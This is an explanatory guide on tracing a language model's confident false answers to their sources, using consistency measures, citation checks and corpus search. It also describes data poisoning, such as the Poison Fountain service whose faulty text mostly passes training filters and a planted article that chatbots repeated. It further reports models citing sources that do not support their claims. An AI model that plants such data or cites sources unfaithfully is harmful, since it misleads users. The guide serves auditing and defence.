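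An auditor needs a confidence measure that ranks individual answers by how likely they are to be right, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. In languages with little training text, every probability-based method that *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested ranked answers poorly, which is a problem for auditing local topics in those languages.

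### Agreement across repeated answers

Anyone with a chat window can ask the same question ten times and see how far the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a standard measure. Their method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The simplest version needs only the text of the answers. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, writes it as:

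H = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose nine of ten answers give Marrowby six bells and one gives eight:

H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

If the answers split five and five:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The entropy is 0 when all ten answers match and reaches its maximum of about 2.30 when all ten differ. An even split between two numbers gives a much lower entropy than the scattered answers of a pure guess. Such a split may mean that the corpus contained both numbers, because disputed facts can also raise the entropy.

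Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning was higher for the wrong answer 69% of the time. The grouping can go wrong, as it did on a question about when a television service launched, where the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply. To make such errors less likely, an auditor should ask for one number or name, in a fixed format.

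An auditor uses the score in the opposite way from its inventors. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to catch arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and they explicitly set aside consistent errors that come from bad training data. For an auditor, a high score suggests a guess with no source to find, while a false answer with a low score is worth investigating. (The terminology is treacherous here, since *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "confabulation" for errors that recur under every phrasing.)

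Asking a question ten times in the same wording tests only the randomness in the model's sampling. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompt instead, such as by shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question. Their self-consistency score is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt get the same answer. If nine out of ten versions gave "six" and the other gave a different answer, the score would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, just above their threshold of 0.8 for a stable answer. An even split between two answers would score 0.5.

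On a set of medical questions, the models' accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between prompt versions, yet the answers to more than half of the questions changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, accuracy was similar but the errors were mostly stable. That fits the idea that false text produces stable errors, though Ganesh and colleagues didn't trace any of them to a document. They also found that existing hallucination detectors, in effect, measure consistency rather than correctness.

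It also makes sense to spread the repeats over several days, in case the developer changes the service. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored consistency as a separate criterion.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that when nine in ten samples from a base model, which has had no post-training, agree on an answer, that answer is right close to 90% of the time. The paper's explanation is that pre-training tends to make easy improvements to a model's predictions. If a model put 90% of its probability on answers that were right only 70% of the time, it could improve its predictions by shifting some of that probability elsewhere. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, broke this calibration, and so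 did asking the model to reason step by step before answering. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to the chat models that most auditors test.

Calibration is also only an average over many questions, so a well-calibrated base model can still be confidently wrong about Marrowby if its corpus was wrong.

### Whether a confident false answer has a source

Hallucination is the main alternative explanation for a false answer on an obscure topic, and theory roughly predicts how common it should be. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) first linked hallucination to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

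An estimate from Alan Turing's work links hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training data. If many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more, and the share of single appearances estimates how large the missing part is. A model can't work out a missing birthday from the others, so if it answers at all, it has to guess. The predicted hallucinations come from these guesses, not from models forgetting facts they met once. In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once.

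The bound is weaker for bells than for birthdays. Leaving out the terms for corpus size and calibration, it reads:

error rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − 2/(number of possible wrong answers)

A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the subtraction hardly matters. If there are ten plausible wrong answers for the number of bells in a village tower, the subtraction is 0.2, and a 20% share of single appearances gives a minimum error rate of zero. The result also applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from the corpus as a separate cause that their bound doesn't cover, so the bound can't be used to tell which cause produced a particular wrong answer.

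A steady wrong answer is often a hallucination. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that 10–40% of hallucinations passed the study's threshold for high certainty, and *HACK* (2025) put the share at 9–43%. Both looked at questions that the models could answer correctly in other settings, so the errors can be explained without a false training document. Rewording the question might expose some of these hallucinations by bringing out the right answer.

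Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter test, counting an error as self-consistent only if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers well, with ranking scores of 0.82–0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For self-consistent errors, the scores fell to 0.36–0.54. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones but fewer of the other kind, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause these errors, but they didn't test either explanation.

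The share of consistent false answers that come from false documents depends heavily on how often hallucinations are consistent. Suppose an auditor has 100 false answers, of which 5 are learned falsehoods and 95 are hallucinations. If all 5 learned falsehoods and a quarter of the hallucinations are consistent, only 17% of the consistent false answers come from false documents. If only one in fifty hallucinations is consistent, the share is 72%.

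The auditor can estimate that proportion for the model they are testing by asking the same question about villages they have invented. No document gives the number of bells in those towers, so any steady answer must be a hallucination. Real villages with known numbers are another control. If the model answers "six" for most towers that actually have five or eight, six is its default, and the answer for Marrowby needs no special explanation.

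A confident falsehood is more likely to have a source if the model rarely guesses, and models may be guessing less as they learn to decline questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions, the leading models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In the current results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right, and two versions of Gemini 4 have a hallucination rate of 4%. The test doesn't show how these models handle questions about village churches, though, and a low hallucination rate can mean that a model declines most questions.

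### What agreement between models adds

Suppose a second company's model also gives Marrowby six bells. If each model independently guessed "six" for 40% of unfamiliar towers, both would give that answer 16% of the time by chance. Both may also have learned from accurate pages that village towers often have six bells. Agreement on an arbitrary detail, such as the name of a bell-founder who never existed, is much harder to explain without a shared text. Auditors should therefore ask for details that a model couldn't guess from what is typical.

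Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

P(both accept) = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each rate is 10%, both models would accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors were independent, and 3.3% of the time if the correlation were 0.26.

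The correlation of 0.26 comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who compared models from different families by reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Within a family, the correlation was 0.36. But choosing models from different families did not consistently reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. That share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Belonging to different families is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent.

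Estimates of how often models share errors vary widely, partly because of the type of question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap with open questions. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 87% leaves out models that answered correctly. Still, a multiple-choice list limits models to the same few wrong answers, so an auditor should let each model supply its own answer.

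*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more wrong answers if they had the same developer or underlying design. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, so shared errors may not go away as models improve.

If nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer, the auditor should first recheck the answer recorded as correct, since its source may be out of date. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven test questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option, which the answer key marked as wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

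Shared training data weakens agreement as evidence that a claim is true. If both developers trained on the same Wikipedia snapshot, the two models are repeating one page, and their agreement counts as only one source. The overlap is less of a problem for tracing the claim, because it narrows the search to text that both developers probably had. Training on another model's output is worse for the auditor. One model may have hallucinated the six bells, and the second may have learned them from its answers. The second model's claim is then a learned falsehood, but its source is a chatbot's reply that may never have appeared on any web page.

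Comparing models with different training cutoffs can be more useful than comparing models from different companies. If a developer's older model answers "eight" and its successor answers "six", the false text may have entered the corpus between the two cutoffs, or the change could be an accident of retraining. If another developer's models switch from eight to six over the same period, an accident becomes less likely, and the auditor can search for the false text within that range of dates.

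## Checking a claim against the sources the model cites

Many chatbots attach links to their answers, so when a model cites a page for its claim that Marrowby has six bells, the auditor can quickly open it. The model may have learned the number somewhere else, but the check is still worthwhile because the page may lead to an older one with the same error, and because some cited pages don't exist or don't mention bells.

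*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's purpose. An auditor needs to ask the first two, then ask about dates, independence and retrieval.

| Question | What a "no" means for the audit |
|---|---|
| Does the cited page exist? | The model invented the reference, or the page has gone offline. The claim itself may still be a learned falsehood. |
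| Does it contain the claim? | The claim came from another page, from the weights or from a guess. |
| Did it contain the claim before the training cutoff? | The model can't have learned the claim there, but the page may have copied an older one. |
| Does it rest on anything independent? | The page is poor evidence that the claim is true. It could still be the training source. |
| Did the system retrieve it while answering? | The model produced both the claim and the reference from its weights. |

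### Dead links and invented references

If a link doesn't load, the model may have made it up, or it may lead to a real page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell these cases apart. The researchers tested links from ten systems with web search. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links didn't load. Between 3.0% and 13.3% also had no archived copy, and the researchers counted these as invented.

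The archive had no copy of any broken link cited by four OpenAI search models. But about two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had once been real pages, so a broken link from that agent is worth looking up in the archive.

Rao and colleagues describe their counts of invented links as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive raise the counts, because a real page that nobody archived counts as invented. This mistake is most likely with small, little-visited sites, which an audit of obscure topics depends on. The check may also become less informative over time, because a working link from a model that has a tool for testing links shows only that the tool worked. When the researchers gave three newer models such a tool, the share of broken links in the final answers fell below 1%.

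References to books and papers need a more lenient test. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found 49.34% of them fully correct. The rest weren't all invented, because the study counted a typing error the same as a wrong title. An auditor should search for the title and the authors separately before concluding that a work doesn't exist.

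Finding a model's reference in a published bibliography no longer proves that the cited work exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a similar rise at the main American conference on computing education, from 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One invented paper in its sample had a plausible list of authors, all prominent in the field, who had published nothing together that year. A model trained on papers that contain invented references could learn those references, so the auditor has to find the cited work itself.

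### Whether the page contains the claim

A page the model cites may be real and on the right subject but still not contain the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, measured how often this happens in medicine. Their program, SourceCheckup, writes medical questions, collects models' answers and checks each statement against the sources the model cites for it. They ran it on seven models with 800 questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers.

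Even with GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one. If unsupported statements occurred independently, answers with only three statements would contain at least one 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Unsupported statements therefore probably cluster in certain answers, so an auditor who finds one bad citation has reason to check the rest of that answer closely.

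A language model makes the judgments in SourceCheckup. The 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* reports that these judgments matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

In a larger audit, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 Stack Exchange questions on subjects from law to programming. They compared 761,495 sentences that cited a web page with the text of that page, and found that 30.6% misrepresented it, ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. Most sentences had either full support or none, so an auditor can usually decide quickly whether a page supports a sentence.

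The same audit found that 27.1% of citations led to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Auditors therefore still have reason to read sources that look reputable.

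These rates are uncertain. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the distinct addresses, and a page may have changed between the model's search and their download. All these systems are also older than today's best, but better search may not fix the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested deep research agents and found that factual accuracy fell as they searched more deeply, even though their links still worked and led to relevant pages.

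If the cited page describes Marrowby's church but doesn't mention bells, the auditor should not count it as a source for the number of bells. The answer may still be worth tracing, because the model could have learned "six" elsewhere and cited this page only because it is about the village.

### Dates and independence

A page that gives six bells today may not have done so before the cutoff. If an archived copy from before the cutoff gives eight, the error was probably introduced later, and the model is unlikely to have learned it from that page. If the archive has no copy from that period, it remains unknown whether the page contained the error then.

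Some sites are too new to be in a model's training data. xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, in October 2025. In January 2026 the *Guardian* found that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, cited it nine times in reply to more than a dozen questions, according to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*. The subjects included the historian Richard Evans and, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia only on more obscure topics, not on those where the site was known for misleading claims.

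The accounts differ on whether ChatGPT cites Grokipedia. heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that ChatGPT used the site's content without listing it as a source. Gizmodo obtained similar citations in its own test, so ChatGPT cited the site at least some of the time, but a dozen or so chosen questions can't show how often. Any model with a training cutoff before October 2025 must have learned its facts elsewhere, even if it now cites Grokipedia for them.

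Two pages may also count as one source. Much of Grokipedia's text appears to come from Wikipedia, so if both list six bells at Marrowby, one may have copied the other, which is known as circular sourcing. The copy could still help the auditor if it preserves an error that Wikipedia's editors have since removed.

The number of pages that support a claim is an equally poor guide when one organisation wrote them all, because they are not independent evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. None of the reports named an author. According to the researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout, an advertising firm created the site with money from the Israeli government.

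For each page, the auditor should check what the writer relied on, such as a visit to the tower, a parish record or just another website. A page with no basis for its claim is poor evidence that Marrowby has six bells, but a model could have learned the number from it as easily as from a carefully researched page.

### Retrieved or learned

In February 2026 the journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist and put Germain in first place. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of what followed. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

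The chatbots got the championship claim through retrieval, not training, despite the title of Schneier's post. Developers take much longer than a day to train and release a model, so the weights of the models in use can't have contained the claim. The systems must have fetched the article or text based on it. Germain noticed that the chatbots sometimes suggested the article might be a joke. After he added the line "this is not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. That edit could change what the systems retrieved, but not the weights of a finished model.

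Repeating the question without web search would show whether the false claim comes from the search results or from the model's weights. With search off, a model trained before February 2026 should have no answer about the championship, or should invent a different winner each time. The auditor needs to start a new conversation, because the old one may still contain an earlier search result. The article could also enter a later training corpus. If a future model names Germain with search off, it will have learned the falsehood in training.

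Comparing the two answers can also reveal errors that are hidden when the model uses search. If the model answers "eight" for Marrowby with search and "six" without it, the weights contain a false answer that an auditor would miss if they tested the model only with search.

Some services don't let users switch search off, but an auditor can still check whether the answer changes after a correction is published online. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after publishing its articles on them, and multiple models gave misinformation both times. If an answer becomes right soon after a correction appears, the chatbot has probably retrieved the correction. If the answer stays wrong, the falsehood may be in the model's weights, but the chatbot may also have failed to search or found the wrong pages. Full Fact's test therefore shows that publishing a correction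 doesn't reliably fix the answers, but it doesn't show where the errors came from.

A test published two days later had a more encouraging result. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse.

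The two tests used different claims, so their results don't contradict each other. Fact-checkers also respond quickly to propaganda about a war, which gives a chatbot fact-checks to retrieve, but probably nobody will publish one about the bells of Marrowby.

### Citing a page without using it

Even if the system retrieved the cited page, the model may have taken the answer from its weights. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depended on the cited document. If a model learned the answer "six" in training and then cites a page that agrees, the page supports the claim but didn't cause the model to make it. The model might even cite a page about Marrowby's six pubs because the word "six" appears there.

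Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that it didn't cite for that sentence.
3. They ask again, with the originally cited passage still in place, and see whether the citation moves to the altered one.

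In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The citation moved in 52 of 371 cases (14.0%) on one set of questions based on Wikipedia. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia sets, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the four added words, the model never cited the altered passage for the same sentence. Three versions of the model with extra training to search and answer correctly did no better overall.

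Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Their test shows that matching words can attract a citation, which is a slightly different finding. The model may have used the Ledger article for its first answer and still have cited the cartoon in the second because the words matched. The result comes from models with 7 billion weights, so the exact rate may not hold for larger ones. Still, the danger for an auditor is that a page repeating the wording of a false claim can attract the citation without having contributed to the answer.

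*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines the model's internal computation and counts a citation as faithful only if that computation used the document to construct the answer. It also tests whether changing particular components can add missing citations or suppress spurious ones. An auditor with only a chat window can't inspect that computation, and a reply can look the same whether or not its citation is faithful. These experiments give reason to doubt OpenAI's statement to the *Guardian* that ChatGPT "clearly shows which sources informed a response through citations".

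Checking support automatically doesn't solve the problem. In their value-substitution experiments, Abbas and colleagues used a standard program that judges whether a passage supports a statement. It couldn't distinguish answers that came from the weights from answers that came from the passages. For one model, its ranking score was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The program was partly at fault, because the altered passages gave a different date from the model's answer, and a careful reader would have noticed. But if an unaltered passage agrees with the answer, even a careful reader would find nothing wrong.

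The substitution test works better, and an auditor can run it on most chatbots by switching off search and pasting the altered passages into the prompt. The alteration has to include the title. When Abbas and colleagues changed the body of each passage but forgot the title, the apparent share of answers from the weights roughly doubled. In about a quarter of cases, their largest model, with about 15 billion weights, did something they hadn't planned for: it gave the altered value but objected that the source looked wrong and stated the value it had learned in training. Such an objection is useful to an auditor. If the model replies that the page gives nine bells but that it believes there are six, its weights can produce the false number, six.

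### Recognising a bad document

Once the auditor has a candidate page, someone has to judge whether its content is false. The Poison Fountain service provides a hard test because it produces deliberately faulty text and code for website owners to feed to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and checked a random sample of 322 by hand.

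Three members of the research team read every document and marked it as defective if it contained a false factual claim, broken logic, a call to a nonexistent software function or misuse of a real one. By majority vote, 219 of the 322 documents (68.0%) had at least one defect. Among the text documents, 41.8% stated a fabricated fact. One was a fluent report of a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals, a real team, and the "Fort Worth Astros", an invented one.

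The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.92. Six language models, using the same four definitions, agreed with the human labels at only 0.16 to 0.57. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of documents on which the raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A rater who called every document defective would match the human labels 68% of the time in this sample, but *pₑ* would also be 68%, so kappa would be 0.

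Suppose instead that a model marked 68% of the documents as defective, as the humans did. Chance agreement would be 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56%. A kappa of 0.16 would then mean that the model matched the human labels on about 63% of documents, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean about 81%. For two people with the same rates, 0.92 would mean about 97%. (The figure for the three annotators is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, so the comparison is approximate.)

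High agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were right, since all three could have missed the same false fact. They also knew that the service exists to spread errors, whereas someone who found the baseball report by chance and didn't follow baseball could easily believe it. Developers' filters offer little protection either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the service's code through the filters that prepared the training data for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code.

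Language models can do much better on a narrower task. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, a small OpenAI model classified questions and sources and compared sentences with the pages they cited. It agreed with human judges at kappas of 0.79 to 0.88. To judge the Poison Fountain documents, a model had to detect on its own that a team or software function didn't exist. The two studies used different material and models, but the difference in task probably explains much of the gap in performance.

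An auditor can therefore have a model check whether each of hundreds of cited pages contains the claim it is cited for, with a person reviewing a sample of the model's decisions. Deciding whether a page is accurate requires a trusted reference, as in the medical knowledge-graph screen, or someone who knows the subject. The model under audit is an especially poor judge of accuracy, because if it learned "six" from a bad page, it will probably rate that page as correct.

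## Searching the training text for the claim

If a developer has published its training corpus, an auditor can search it for mentions of the six bells of Marrowby instead of guessing which pages the model saw. Only a few models have a public corpus. For the rest, the auditor can search web text that probably overlaps with the corpus, or test whether the model can continue a passage from a suspected source.

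### How exact search works

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this by sorting the corpus in advance. Their index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of the words that start there. For the text "six bells hang above six pews", the list looks like this:

| Row | Position in the text | Words from that position on |
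|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | above six pews |
| 2 | 2 | bells hang above six pews |
| 3 | 3 | hang above six pews |
| 4 | 6 | pews |
| 5 | 1 | six bells hang above six pews |
| 6 | 5 | six pews |

Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To count "six", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it (5 and 6), which gives two occurrences. It finds those rows by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Doubling the corpus adds one more halving, so 4.6 trillion tokens need only about 42. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. It needs seven bytes of storage per token, or about 10 terabytes for that corpus.

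Infini-gram needs a phrase to search for. OLMoTrace, a tool from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes its phrases from the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of words in the answer that occur verbatim in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the rarest runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
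3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The tool measures a run's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

P(run) = *p*(*w₁*) × *p*(*w₂*) × … × *p*(*wₙ*)

The tool scores a run of tokens by multiplying together each token's frequency in the corpus, and it keeps the lowest-scoring runs first. A run of five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus scores 10⁻¹⁰. A run of two tokens that each occur once in ten million tokens scores 10⁻¹⁴, so the tool would keep the shorter run first. Ranking runs by length alone produced less relevant documents.

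For the model OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training. In 98 test conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the documents from 0 to 3 for relevance to the question and answer. The first document listed scored 1.82 on average, and 63.3% of these documents scored at least 2. The top five documents averaged 1.50, and 55.1% of them scored at least 2. A human expert had given similar ratings to an earlier version.

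More than a third of the top-ranked documents were therefore off topic or too general. Even a relevant document may not contain the claim. For example, a page about Marrowby's church could score well without mentioning bells.

The tool can return irrelevant matches because it compares words, not meanings. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a post by infini-gram's lead developer, gives the example of an answer that says Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy". The corpus may contain the same words about someone else.

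In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of Willison, and the model falsely gave Anthropic as Willison's employer. OLMoTrace matched stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", and none of the documents it highlighted were related to Willison. Searching for "Simon Willison" near "Anthropic" would have been more useful, but it would probably return many pages, because Willison often writes about Anthropic's models. Those pages could lead a model to connect the two names even if none contains the false claim.

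OLMoTrace covered three Ai2 models in early 2025, and Ai2 announced in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the tool also works with the Olmo 3 family. It still supports only Ai2's own open models. Auditors can write their own searches with infini-gram, whose *API Endpoint* lists the complete corpora of two OLMo 2 models and one OLMoE model, but not Olmo 3's. To search Olmo 3's data this way, an auditor can download it and build an index.

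### A search for Marrowby's bells

Suppose OLMo 2 generates the answer "The church tower at Marrowby has six bells." The auditor runs four searches on the model's training corpus. The village and the search counts are invented.

| Search | Matches |
|---|---|
| The church tower at Marrowby has six bells | 0 |
| Marrowby | 60 |
| Marrowby AND six bells | 9 |
| Marrowby AND eight bells | 2 |

The lack of matches for the full sentence means little, since a model usually rewords facts. The 60 matches for the name show that the corpus mentions the village, though rarely. The AND searches count places where the two phrases occur within 100 tokens of each other, a limit the auditor can raise to 1,000.

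The auditor then reads the nine documents. Seven are copies of one old encyclopedia page that says Marrowby has six bells. Another says that the next village has six, and the last is a sea story in which a sailor from Marrowby wakes at six bells. The two documents with "eight bells" are the county's register of towers and a bell-ringers' newsletter. If training used each document once, it included the false number seven times and the true one twice. It is therefore plausible that the model learned the false number from these documents, even though all seven copies come from one page.

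An auditor should include other ways of writing the number in the search. Infini-gram applies OR before AND, so "Marrowby AND six bells OR 6 bells OR ring of six" finds passages where the village's name appears near any of the three phrases.

Very common words can make the count wrong. If one part of an AND search has more than 50,000 matches, the service checks a random sample of 50,000 and marks the result as approximate. If a million documents contain "bells", the sample covers 5% of them, and a search for "Marrowby AND bells" would miss all nine relevant documents 63% of the time (0.95⁹). The auditor can raise the limit to 500,000 or search for the rarer phrase "six bells".

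### What a match supports

If the corpus contains a document that lists six bells at Marrowby, the model could have learned the number there, but it may not have. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. Methods that estimate a document's influence address causation, but they have their own weaknesses.

A short match is weak evidence that the model copied even a phrase, because short matches can occur by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared human-written text with a 360-billion-token corpus that did not contain that text, the longest match leading up to a typical word was about six tokens. OLMo 2's corpus is more than ten times larger, so chance matches there should be longer. The auditor should look for passages that state the same fact about the same subject, even if few words match.

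A useful control is to search for wrong answers the model didn't give. If "Marrowby AND five bells" and "Marrowby AND seven bells" also return several documents, a few matches for "six bells" aren't surprising. If only "Marrowby AND six bells" returns documents, the match is stronger evidence.

The control also helps to estimate how much a match should change the auditor's view. Suppose an audit turns up 5 learned falsehoods and 24 hallucinations, all confident and consistent, and a search finds a document with the false claim for 90% of the learned falsehoods and, by coincidence, for 10% of the hallucinations. Of the answers with a match, 65% would then be learned falsehoods, up from 17% before the search. Of the answers without a match, about 2% would be learned falsehoods. The 90% and 10% rates are assumptions, and the 2% figure depends heavily on how thorough the search is.

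### What no match leaves open

If the index covers the whole corpus, a zero count shows that those exact words are absent. The false claim may still appear as "half a dozen bells", as a 6 beside Marrowby in a table, or in another language. The developer may also have had a language model reword the page, and false claims often survive rewording. An auditor should therefore try synonyms and digits, translate the claim into any language people are likely to use when writing about the subject, and, if possible, search by similarity of meaning.

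When no document contains a false claim, counting how often its subject appears can help explain the claim. In Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), researchers replaced parts of drug names with invented strings and compared Olmo 3's answers. For 51–59% of the drugs, the model showed little sign of knowing the particular drug. For another 12–18%, it seemed to rely on the name's ending, such as "-pril", which many related drugs share. An infini-gram search of the corpus showed that the model relied more on the ending for drugs that appeared less often.

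A model might place Marrowby in the north or east of England because many villages there have names ending in "-by". If the corpus hardly mentions a village and never gives the number of its bells, a model that states a number probably guessed it.

### What many copies support

Seven copies of a page are only one source for the number of bells, but each copy gave the model another chance to learn the claim, unless the developer removed the duplicates before training.

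The developer of infini-gram also wrote the software that removed duplicates from Olmo 3's web text. The software looks for repeated passages of about 500 characters and keeps one copy, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*. After exact duplicates had been removed, this step cut the remaining dataset by 14%. A single sentence about bells is much shorter than 500 characters, so it could survive on many pages if the surrounding text differed.

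An auditor should search the text used in training, not the larger collection from which the developer selected it. Ai2 collected about 9.3 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 but built a pre-training mix of 5.9 trillion, so a page in the larger collection may never have reached the model. Developers may also use some sources more than once, so even the number of times a claim appears in the final mix is only a rough guide to how often the model was trained on it.

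### Searching outside a closed corpus

Most commercial developers don't let outsiders search their training text. The auditor can instead search Common Crawl, which many developers draw on. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the storage needed for such searches with a compressed index about 7% the size of an ordinary suffix array. Its search service, described in *API Endpoint*, covers seven monthly crawls from January to July 2025, with about 65 terabytes of text. That is roughly 6.5% of Common Crawl, which held about a petabyte in 2025.

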